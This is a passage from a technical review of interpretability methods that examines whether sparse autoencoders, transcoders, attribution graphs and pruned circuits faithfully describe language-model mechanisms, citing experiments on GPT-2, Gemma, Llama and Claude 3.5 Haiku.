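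The predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation. The similarity would be near 1 if the only problem were that the reconstructions are too short, by about 10% in the Gemma SAEs. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. If the subject's number lies partly in such a subspace, the error will contain it on every sentence, as in the example with the frozen error.

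The part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict may be harder to remove. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew wider at the same sparsity, although it shrank slightly in some other layers. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were somewhat less interpretable. They suspect that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that a larger SAE could learn. If so, larger SAEs would shrink the error nodes in a circuit without eliminating them.

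Both parts matter, because each raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size. Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10% of the total error from the SAE reconstructions of earlier components. Someone building a circuit could use this to trace a little of an error node back to known features, but most of the node would remain unexplained.

### Loss recovered

The usual measure of an SAE's effect on the output isn't KL divergence but prediction loss, the average of −log P for the token that actually comes next in a text. Researchers often report it as

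loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_model)

where the three losses come from the model with the activation ablated, with the reconstruction in its place, and without any change. The formula resembles the faithfulness score and is just as sensitive to its baseline. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, give a loss of 3.139 for GPT-2 small and an increase of 0.145 for one of their SAEs. If ablation reduced the model to guessing evenly among its 50,257 tokens, L_ablated would be 10.82 and the loss recovered 98%. If ablation only raised the loss to 5, the same SAE would recover 92%.

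A small loss gap is also weaker evidence than a close match between the output distributions. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the reconstruction gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. If the first token comes next in the text, the loss is identical, although the KL divergence is 0.90 nats and the most likely token has changed. Positive and negative gaps on different tokens can also cancel in the average, as errors on different prompts do in the faithfulness score.

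For one context, the expected loss gap and the KL divergence differ only in their weights:

loss gap = Σₜ P_text(t) log(P_M(t) / P_SAE(t))

KL(M‖SAE) = Σₜ P_M(t) log(P_M(t) / P_SAE(t))

P_text(t) is how often token t follows that context in the text. If the model predicted the text perfectly, the two quantities would be equal, so for a good model they usually rise and fall together. They differ where the model is systematically wrong. A faithful reconstruction should reproduce the model's mistakes, but correcting them lowers the loss gap.

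*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports reconstructions that lowered the prediction loss below the original model's, but whose KL divergence from the model was about 4.5 times that of an ordinary TopK SAE with the same number of active features. The paper attributes this to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction, which shifts probability towards the correct token. It therefore treats the higher KL divergence as expected from this mechanism, not as a sign of degraded reconstruction. Even if this is right, a circuit built on such reconstructions would explain a predictor with lower loss than the model under study, not the model itself.

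### Training on the model's output

Braun and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs optimise the wrong thing, since a direction can be large in an activation and hardly matter to the output. Their end-to-end SAEs replace the reconstruction term in the training loss with the KL divergence between the model's output with and without the SAE:

loss = KL(output with SAE, original output) + sparsity penalty

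The model's weights stay fixed while the SAE trains. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE used 69.4 active features per token and increased the model's loss by 0.145, while an end-to-end SAE used 27.5 and increased it by 0.144.

The end-to-end SAE reproduced the activations of every later layer much worse than the ordinary SAE did, so the model may have reached similar outputs by a different computation. Braun and colleagues' second version adds a penalty on the differences in later layers. It used 36.8 features on average and increased the loss by 0.125, and its errors in the later layers were close to the ordinary SAE's. This version suits circuit work better than the first, because a circuit is also a claim about the later layers.

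Lee and Heimersheim's experiments give another reason for caution. When they pushed activations along the error directions of end-to-end SAEs, the output changed little at first, then rapidly from a distance of about 50. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. Pushing along the features of end-to-end SAEs affected the output no more than pushing along those of ordinary SAEs, although training end-to-end SAEs on the output was supposed to find the features that matter most to it.

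Full end-to-end training takes a lot of compute, but much of its benefit seems to be available with less. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) trained SAEs in the ordinary way and added the KL term for only the last 25 million tokens, which reduced the loss gap by 20–50%. Small adjustments to the model's weights after the SAE also helped, but combining the methods added little. Karvonen infers that ordinary SAEs share one easily corrected source of error. Results on other tests of the features were mixed. For example, fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs better at isolating single attributes but worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. Karvonen expects smaller errors to help circuit analysis, which is plausible but still needs to be tested on circuits.

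### A certificate for the reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn the loss gap into a formal guarantee. They first run an SAE on calibration text and collect every feature that is ever among the 64 strongest. On fresh text they then measure three quantities:

- the proxy risk, which is the loss when the model runs on reconstructions that use only the collected features;
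- the reconstruction loss gap, the average absolute difference between the model's loss and its loss with the full reconstruction;
- the support mismatch, the share of samples that need a feature outside the collection.

The original model's expected loss then satisfies

model's loss ≤ proxy risk + loss gap + Δ × mismatch

where Δ is the widest range the loss can cover, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. Further terms allow for the limited number of samples. The certificate counts as informative if the right-hand side is lower than the loss from guessing evenly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits. To keep the loss bounded, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the model's probabilities half and half with even guessing.

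The table gives their results for SAEs at six layers of Llama-3-8B. The last column is the bound with unlimited samples.

| Layer | Loss gap (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Same top token | Bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.86 | 11.14 | 0% | 25.24 |
| 16 | 5.45 | 5.93 | 18% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 3.45 | 3.87 | 36% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 2.96 | 47% | 10.72 |
| 28 | 2.56 | 3.06 | 50% | 10.55 |
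| 30 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 67% | 7.17 |

Layer 20 passes even though the reconstruction changes the model's top token almost two times in three, because the inequality allows a large gap. When the reconstruction makes predictions worse, the proxy risk is roughly the model's own loss plus the gap, so the bound is roughly the model's loss plus twice the gap. The model's loss is 5.29 bits, so if the mismatch is zero, the gap can be as large as (16.97 − 5.29) / 2 = 5.84 bits. A reconstruction could therefore make the correct token 57 times less likely, on geometric average, and still pass.

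Loss and KL divergence also rank layers 24 and 28 differently. Layer 28 has the smaller loss gap and matches the model's top token slightly more often, but its full output distribution is further from the model's.

The bound also depends on the calibration text. At layer 30, increasing that text from 0.28 to 2.24 million tokens, with the same SAE, reduced the mismatch from 25% to 0.3% and the bound, with 10,000 samples, from 12.05 to 7.92 bits. The early layers may have scored low partly because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limited every SAE to 64 features, regardless of how it had been trained. They also found that errors from early layers grew as they passed through the rest of the model, while errors from late layers started smaller and grew little. The differences between layers were much weaker in GPT-2 small.

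Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to predictive behaviour and do not address whether individual features are causal. They also acknowledge that one can bound the model's loss more tightly without an SAE. For a circuit researcher, knowing the measured gap and KL divergence is more useful than knowing whether the certificate passes.

### The text the SAE learned from

An SAE learns features for the text in its training data, so its error term depends partly on that text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) finds that text unlike the training data needs more features and often leaves a larger error. Task prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like" are unusual, so an average error measured on web pages may not apply to them. Ablation can also create activations unlike those the SAE was trained on, so errors recomputed during a circuit test could be larger than those on ordinary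 prompts.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that training SAEs on outside text makes them learn features of the dataset instead of the model. In *FaithfulSAE*, they instead trained SAEs on text that each model generated from only a start-of-text marker. To test stability, they trained two SAEs from different random starting points and counted the features that had a close match in the other SAE. For Pythia-2.8B, 29% of features had a match when the SAEs were trained on self-generated text, compared with 13–22% for three datasets of instructions and answers. For Pythia-1.4B, the advantage over two of the three instruction datasets was negligible.

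For each of the five models in that comparison, the most stable SAEs were trained on one of two web datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, only 9–11% of features had a match, whichever text the SAEs were trained on. Two feature circuits for the same behaviour could therefore share few nodes even if their SAEs differed only in the random starting point.

Training SAEs on self-generated text had other benefits. In five of seven models, these SAEs had a smaller share of "fake features", which Cho and colleagues define as features that fire on more than 10% of random token sequences. The increase in prediction loss also varied less across five evaluation datasets than for SAEs trained on the web dataset FineWeb, though SAEs trained on The Pile, the other web dataset, did about as well. "Faithful" here refers to how well an SAE represents the model's activations, and none of these tests involves a circuit.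 But self-generated text is also useful for evaluation. If the tokens are sampled from the model's own probabilities, P_text equals P_M in the two formulas above, so the average loss gap estimates the KL divergence.

How researchers arrange the training text can matter as much as its source. *Breaking the Block* (2025) compares chat-model SAEs trained on continuous data with SAEs trained on data in blocks. For one SAE size in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the KL divergence between reconstructed and original outputs was 0.0000023 with continuous data and 0.0007 with the better of two block-trained SAEs. Continuous data gave the lowest divergence in 11 of 12 configurations. In the other, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both block-trained SAEs did better.

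## Same output by a different mechanism

An SAE rewrites the activations that pass between a model's layers, but the model's own weights still do the computation in between, which makes circuits of SAE features awkward to trace. A feature entering an MLP block affects a feature leaving it through thousands of neurons, each with a nonlinear function, so the effect depends on everything else that is active. Marks and colleagues had to estimate such effects from gradients.

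### From representation to computation

Transcoders, which several groups introduced in 2024, remove this obstacle. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output as a sum of a few features, replacing the block's neurons. Transcoders are then connected only through the residual stream and the attention blocks. These connections are linear if the experimenter holds fixed the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation (the rescaling of activations before each block). For example, if an early feature has activation 4 and each unit of it adds 0.5 to the input of a later feature, it contributes 2 regardless of which other features are active.

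*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) distinguishes between modelling a representation and modelling a computation. An SAE models a representation by describing what an activation contains. Its features may be inconvenient to work with, but if each has a single meaning and together they account for the activation, they give a valid description of it. A transcoder models how the MLP gets from its input to its output. This introduces a new way to be wrong, because a transcoder can get every training example right by a different method, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. A transcoder that uses a different method may also behave differently from the MLP on inputs unlike its training data.

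Olah suggests that the damage is limited because each transcoder has to reproduce the real output of one block in one nonlinear step, which leaves little room for a different method. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to produce the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. This argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can predict the outputs of several blocks at once.

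### Replacing every MLP

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. A feature at layer k reads the residual stream at that layer and can write to the MLP output of layer k and of every later layer. The prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k

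where a_k holds the activations of the features at layer k, and W_{k→ℓ} holds the directions in which they write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared prediction error at all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

Cross-layer transcoders are meant to shorten circuits. Models often strengthen the same concept over many layers, and per-layer transcoders then find a chain of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of length 7 consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1.

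Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's prediction gives the replacement model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes easy tokens, on which agreement would presumably be higher. The gap is still large, and agreement on the top token is a much looser standard than a low KL divergence. The gap is partly due to accumulating errors. Once an early prediction is slightly off, later features receive activations unlike those in their training data.

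To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the transcoder's error at every layer and token position. In the replacement model, they freeze the patterns and factors at those values and add the errors back as constants.

The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and output probabilities on the prompt it was built for. But it would do so with any transcoder, even one with random weights, because the error constants add back whatever the transcoder misses, as error terms do for an SAE. The matching output is therefore no evidence that the two models use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further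 away. They call similarity of mechanism "mechanistic faithfulness" and measure it by perturbing both models and comparing the effects.

### Attribution graphs and their scores

Since the local model is linear apart from the features' thresholds, the input to each feature is an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes. An attribution graph records these contributions. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the likeliest next tokens. Each connection from a node s to a node t has the strength

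A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the effect of one unit of s on the input of t. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained.

Two scores summarise how much of a graph the features account for. Both take the absolute value of every connection and scale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the connections along it. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from paths starting at prompt tokens rather than at errors. The completeness score is less strict. It is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. It is unrelated to the complement score, despite the similar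 name.

A three-step chain shows how far the scores can diverge. The prompt feeds feature F1, F1 feeds F2, and F2 feeds the output, but F1, F2 and the output each get 20% of their input from errors. The completeness score is 0.8. The replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51, because it counts only paths that start at the prompt and pass through all three steps.

For the phrase "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for transcoders with 10 million features:

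| | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

These figures come from one prompt. The two methods leave nearly the same share of each node's input unexplained, so the gap in the replacement score probably comes from path length. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If these lengths are typical, the expected scores are about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to those in the table. This check is rough because the lengths come from another prompt, but it suggests treating the replacement score with caution, since the score goes up whenever paths get shorter, and skipping a step that the model really takes also shortens a path.

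The scores also ignore cancellation. Contributions of +5 and −5 to the same feature count as two strong influences, although they sum to zero. The scores don't measure computation hidden by freezing the attention patterns either. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which explains almost nothing. The model had selected the right option through its attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

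### Interventions on the original model

Evidence about mechanism has to come from changing the original model. Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation, work out how this would alter the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and insert the altered outputs into the original model with its attention patterns frozen. They then check whether later features and the model's output change as the graph predicts.

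In one case study, Haiku computes 36 + 59. The graph has one path for the last digits and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the last digits were now 9 and 9, which fits the graph. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the answer was 91, but by the same reasoning it should have been 92. The experiment supports a separate path for last digits, but not an exact account of how that path works.

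For a broader test, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in each later feature. The Spearman correlation between the graphs' influence scores and the measured effects was 0.72, so the graphs ranked the effects by size fairly well. The test doesn't show whether the graphs predicted the sign of each effect correctly, because both quantities were unsigned.

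Some of this agreement was also almost automatic. Suppose a graph claims that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a token more likely. Suppressing A will almost always suppress B, because the experimenter inserts the change along the directions A writes, and fixed weights read B from the same residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues point out that only the later effects, on C and on the token, really test the graph. The 0.72 covers both adjacent pairs, like A and B, and pairs further apart, like A and C.

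Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They perturbed it and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes in activations layer by layer. One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is measured relative to the original's change, a similarity of 0.8 already implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so nearly all of the error is in direction rather than size. The discrepancies compounded in later layers, gradually in direction but severely in size, and the size errors were worse with larger transcoders. They suspect the frozen normalisation is responsible, since the original model rescales its activations after a perturbation and the local model can't.

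Their case studies look more successful than this, partly because those tests were coarser. They usually changed whole groups of similar features, checked only whether effects went in the predicted direction, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. To change the output noticeably, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values. A feature's activation is never below zero on ordinary inputs, so these experiments put the model in the kind of state that makes ablation results hard to interpret. The researchers think they needed such large changes because each feature captures only part of a mechanism. That may well be right, but it means the successes are better evidence of which features matter than of how strongly one feature acts on another.

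### A feature the model doesn't have

In a large model, nobody knows the true mechanism with which to compare a transcoder. Olah therefore starts with a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most of the inputs are 0, and the rest lie between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network finds almost exactly these two features for each position in the list.

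Olah then makes one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear over and over, in one experiment as 5% of the data. The transcoder now learns an additional feature of the form

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

which responds specifically to p and writes p as the output. It also alters the features for the first three positions so that they stay off when p appears. The network has no special treatment of p, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network hasn't. The sparsity penalty makes this worthwhile: handling p with the true features takes three active features, while the memorised version takes one. Olah found that such features depended on the product of the two pressures, how often p appears and how strongly training favours sparsity.

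If, for illustration, λ = 2 and b = 5, the new feature's activation on p is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, and the transcoder correctly outputs (1, 1, 1). If the first entry of p drops to 0.9, the true network outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder's feature drops to 2 × 2.9 − 5 = 0.8 and its output is (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). The transcoder matches the true network at p but responds incorrectly to a small change in the input.

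The Jacobian collects these responses in a matrix, with one entry for the effect of each input number on each output number. For the first three positions at p, the two matrices are:

| | Effect on the same position | Effect on each other position |
|---|---|---|
| True network | 1 | 0 |
| Transcoder with the memorised feature | 2 | 2 |

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

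‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

In the example, the three diagonal entries are each off by 1 and the other six by 2, so the penalty is 3 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 27. The ordinary reconstruction loss at p is 0. Computing full Jacobians for a real model would take far too much computation, but multiplying both Jacobians by the same random vector and comparing the results gives an estimate with much less. In the toy model, the added term removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted.

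Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting. A transcoder could satisfy the penalty by adding features with large weights and very negative biases, which affect the Jacobian but are barely active and so have little effect on sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains unwanted traces of those other features, and a transcoder that matched it fully would reproduce them. Matching Jacobians does fit well with the intervention tests, because comparing two models' responses to a small perturbation samples their Jacobians.

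Language models memorise some text, such as software licences, and a faithful transcoder should contain features for it, so a memorised feature isn't necessarily an error. Examining the transcoder alone can't show whether the model or the transcoder did the memorising.

### A step the transcoder leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible failure of the opposite kind in the Copenhagen example. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The shorter cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange, so it leaves out part of the mechanism if the original model does work that way.

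*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a network whose mechanism is known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

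If a is 1 and b is −1, then e = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. When a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It gives 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. The final answer therefore depends on an intermediate step.

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the network's activations perfectly. The per-layer transcoder had second-layer features that took e, f, g and h as inputs, as the real neuron does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features served as a lookup table. Four of them each activated for one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true and produced the final result directly. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false.

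No test on those 16 inputs can reveal the difference, whether it looks at the outputs or at the activations of either layer. An intervention can. Take a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, and set e to 0 after the first layer has run:

| | e | g | i in the network | i in the lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The real second layer depends on e. The lookup table reads the original inputs, so changing e makes no difference to it.

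The sparsity penalty favours the lookup table because a cross-layer feature that is already active can write to more layers with little increase in the penalty. Ameisen and colleagues base the penalty on tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a), where a is the feature's activation, c is a constant and ‖W‖ is the length of all its output directions joined into one long vector. Joining N directions of length 1 gives a vector of length √N, so a feature that writes to four layers has a length of 2, while four separate features have a total length of 4. The tanh function levels off towards 1, which reduces the increase further. If a feature that writes to one layer has c × ‖W‖ × a = 2, its penalty is 0.96. Writing to a second layer with equal strength raises the penalty to 0.99, while adding a second feature of the same strength would add another 0.96.

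One objection is that shallow lookup tables usually need far more features than a computation in steps. A table for four binary inputs needs few features, but the number of input combinations doubles with each added input, and a language model has vastly more combinations. The researchers accept that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger settings, where they expect the shortcut to absorb part, but not all, of the computation.

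They suggest penalising the directions for each layer separately, so that writing to N layers would be penalised about as much as using N features. Someone who had tried a version of this on Qwen 3 models replied that it made little difference to how active features were distributed over the layers. This could be because tanh levels off. If the lengths are added up inside the function, the second layer in the example raises the argument from 2 to 4, but the penalty only from 0.96 to just under 1. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training.

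### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

For real language models, the evidence is indirect. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features per token as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also used existing transcoders to build attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on memorised texts, hand-written prompts and random sentences. Nearly all of the contribution to the top token came from features in the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder, but built up roughly evenly with depth with the per-layer ones.

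Both patterns would appear if cross-layer transcoders skipped intermediate steps, but they would also appear if the transcoders worked as intended, since a concept that persists from layer 0 to layer 10 should appear once, at layer 0. The statistics therefore can't distinguish a persistent feature from a shortcut.

The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" from memory. In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to produce "sell". One promotes all forms of the word, such as "sold" and "selling", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. This suggests that the model adds a small memorised correction to its general grammar. The cross-layer graph connects the output mostly to features in the first two layers that respond to particular tokens or are active almost everywhere,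 which suggests that the model simply looks up the text.

The researchers checked whether the verb features had a role outside the licence. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. Since the features also work on an invented licence, they can't just be part of a memorised one, so the cross-layer graph seems to have missed a step.

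This evidence is not proof, because nobody knows how Gemma actually completes the licence. The researchers acknowledge that the model may use a lookup table, in which case the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The two sets of transcoders also came from different sources, so differences in training could explain part of the contrast.

### When two circuits agree on every input

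Readers of the toy network example disagreed about whether a skipped step matters if all the outputs are right. One argued that faithfulness is about new inputs, and that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it predicts the wrong outputs for them. This reader suggested trying the XOR network on values other than +1 and −1. For example, with a = 0.6, b = −0.6, c = 1 and d = −1, the real network gives e = 0.2, g = 1 and i = 0.2. The 16 training examples don't determine what the lookup table would give.

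One of the researchers liked the test but thought the definition too weak. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, yet a description of how one works would be false of the other. Another reader wondered whether a one-layer transcoder would be good enough if all its outputs were correct. The reply was that it could never be faithful to this network, because the network takes two steps and a transcoder is meant to show how the original solves the task.

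The multiplication example favours the stricter view, for a reason that the first reader could accept. The two descriptions lead to different predictions about what happens when someone intervenes on the program. Repeated addition keeps a running total. Overwriting that total halfway through changes the answer by a predictable amount, and someone who believed that the program used the school method would predict it wrongly. A circuit is also a claim about interventions of this kind, and people intervene on language models whenever they fine-tune or steer them. If two circuits matched on every input and every intervention, it would be hard to say how they differed, but if they don't match, the difference is real and experiments can find it.

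Finding it requires knowing both explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-imaging statistics detected responses in a dead salmon shown photographs of people. Interpretability methods, including SAEs, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate, test it against explicit alternatives and ask whether the data could identify a single explanation. In the XOR network, the 16 inputs and their activations can't distinguish the two explanations, but a single intervention on e can. A researcher who had only the lookup table would have had no reason to try that intervention, because the table's reconstruction was already perfect.

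A more radical response is to study the network's own neurons directly, without a substitute. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that this is possible and that the early evidence for superposition was misread. A circuit made of these neurons can still be incomplete or misinterpreted, but it can't contain a feature that a transcoder has memorised.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has made complete accounts of mechanisms a lower priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes the team's historical aim as "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable components. A complete account has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced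 a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The change of priorities makes mechanistic faithfulness less pressing for some purposes. A monitor that reads a model's activations to catch misbehaviour can be judged by how often it is right, including on new inputs, much as the first reader proposed. But the team's new work also includes investigating why a model took a harmful action. Investigators then need to find the cause inside the model, and a substitute that produces the same output by a different mechanism can lead them to the wrong one.

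## Circuits that score well and still misdescribe the model

A transcoder can add a mechanism that the model doesn't have. A circuit can misdescribe the model even when every node in it is real, because ablating the other nodes changes the inputs to the circuit's nodes and how much those nodes affect the output. The risk is greatest when an algorithm compares many subsets of nodes and keeps the smallest one that scores well. With thousands of nodes to choose from, it may find a subset that produces the right output in a way the intact model never does.

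### Cancellation and normalisation

Suppose the model's preference m for the right verb is the sum of three contributions: 3 from node A, 5 from node B and −5 from node C. Ablating a node sets its contribution to 0.

| Ablated nodes | m |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| B and C | 3 |
| A | 0 |
| B | −2 |
| C | 8 |

A circuit that contains only A has a faithfulness score of 1 and a complement score of 0, both perfect. It even meets Wang and colleagues' stricter completeness criterion, because that criterion removes only nodes that belong to the circuit and so never removes B while keeping C. But ablating B makes the model choose the wrong verb, while someone who trusted this circuit would expect no change.

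Two nodes will rarely cancel this neatly, but a search algorithm can choose from a huge number of combinations of helpful and harmful nodes to ablate, and it selects whichever brings the output closest to the target. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) rules this out with a stricter definition. Nodes count as unimportant on an input only if the output stays the same under every combination of full or partial ablations of them. By that standard, B and C belong in the circuit.

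Normalisation layers can also make a bad circuit score well. Just before the model computes its logits, such a layer divides the residual-stream vector by its length. Suppose the intact model's vector has length 10 and a component of 3 in the direction that promotes the right verb. Division reduces that component to 0.3. If a small circuit leaves a vector of length 1 with a component of 0.6, the component stays at 0.6 after division. The circuit has kept a fifth of the original component but has twice the effect on the output. If the experimenter freezes the divisor at its original value of 10, the circuit's component drops to 0.06. Zero ablation makes this problem worse than mean ablation does, because mean activations still add to the vector's length.

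### Pruned circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Some of the clearest evidence comes from weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most of their weights forced to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that pruning these models gives circuits about 16 times smaller than those from pruned dense models with a similar prediction loss. Ablating the circuits severely damaged performance, so their nodes were necessary.

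A 2026 replication on models trained on simple stories also found that weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and that the circuits looked interpretable. It then tested whether the circuits were faithful. The pruning algorithm searches for a small set of nodes that gives a low loss on the task, and in the replication it set all other nodes to zero.

One task was to complete sentences of the form "when [name] [action]," with "he" or "she". The replication changed the correct answers to "is" after male names and "when" after female names, which is nonsensical English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to an average probability of about 95% for the new answer. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. This difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for a behaviour the model was never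 trained to have, so choosing what to ablate can evidently create a behaviour as well as isolate an existing one.

Other circuits gave sensible answers by a different mechanism from the intact model's. In the intact model, one attention head attended strongly from the end of the sentence back to the name. The pruned circuit had none of the nodes that compute this attention pattern, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the only value nodes it kept (nodes that supply the information a head moves) were strongly active on names and nearly inactive on other tokens. It therefore left out how the model finds the name, a large part of the task.

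Some nodes also changed roles. One was positive on male names in the intact model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Another appeared to detect questions after pruning, but in the intact model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. Labels based on the pruned model would be wrong for both nodes in the intact model. Even without pruning, a node's role may differ between tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

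The last experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the correct next word is the pronoun for the first person. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had different genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by finding the first person's gender, or by finding the second person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The intact model got 81% of same-gender prompts right, against 89% of different-gender prompts, so it can't have been relying on the second method.

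The replication ran the pruning algorithm 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to 0 on same-gender prompts. Those circuits relied on the shortcut, which could not be detected from their scores on the original prompts.

Freezing the normalisation led to much larger circuits at the same loss, as expected if the pruned circuits had benefited from amplification. It improved results on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worsened them in the smaller one, so amplification can't be the whole explanation. Zero ablation may matter more. The replication used it because it usually gave smaller circuits, while the original work used mean ablation. The replication's author later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have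 added about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The results are therefore strong evidence against optimising only size and loss, but they don't show that the original circuits have the same faults or that weight-sparse training is a bad idea.

### What carries over to SAE circuits

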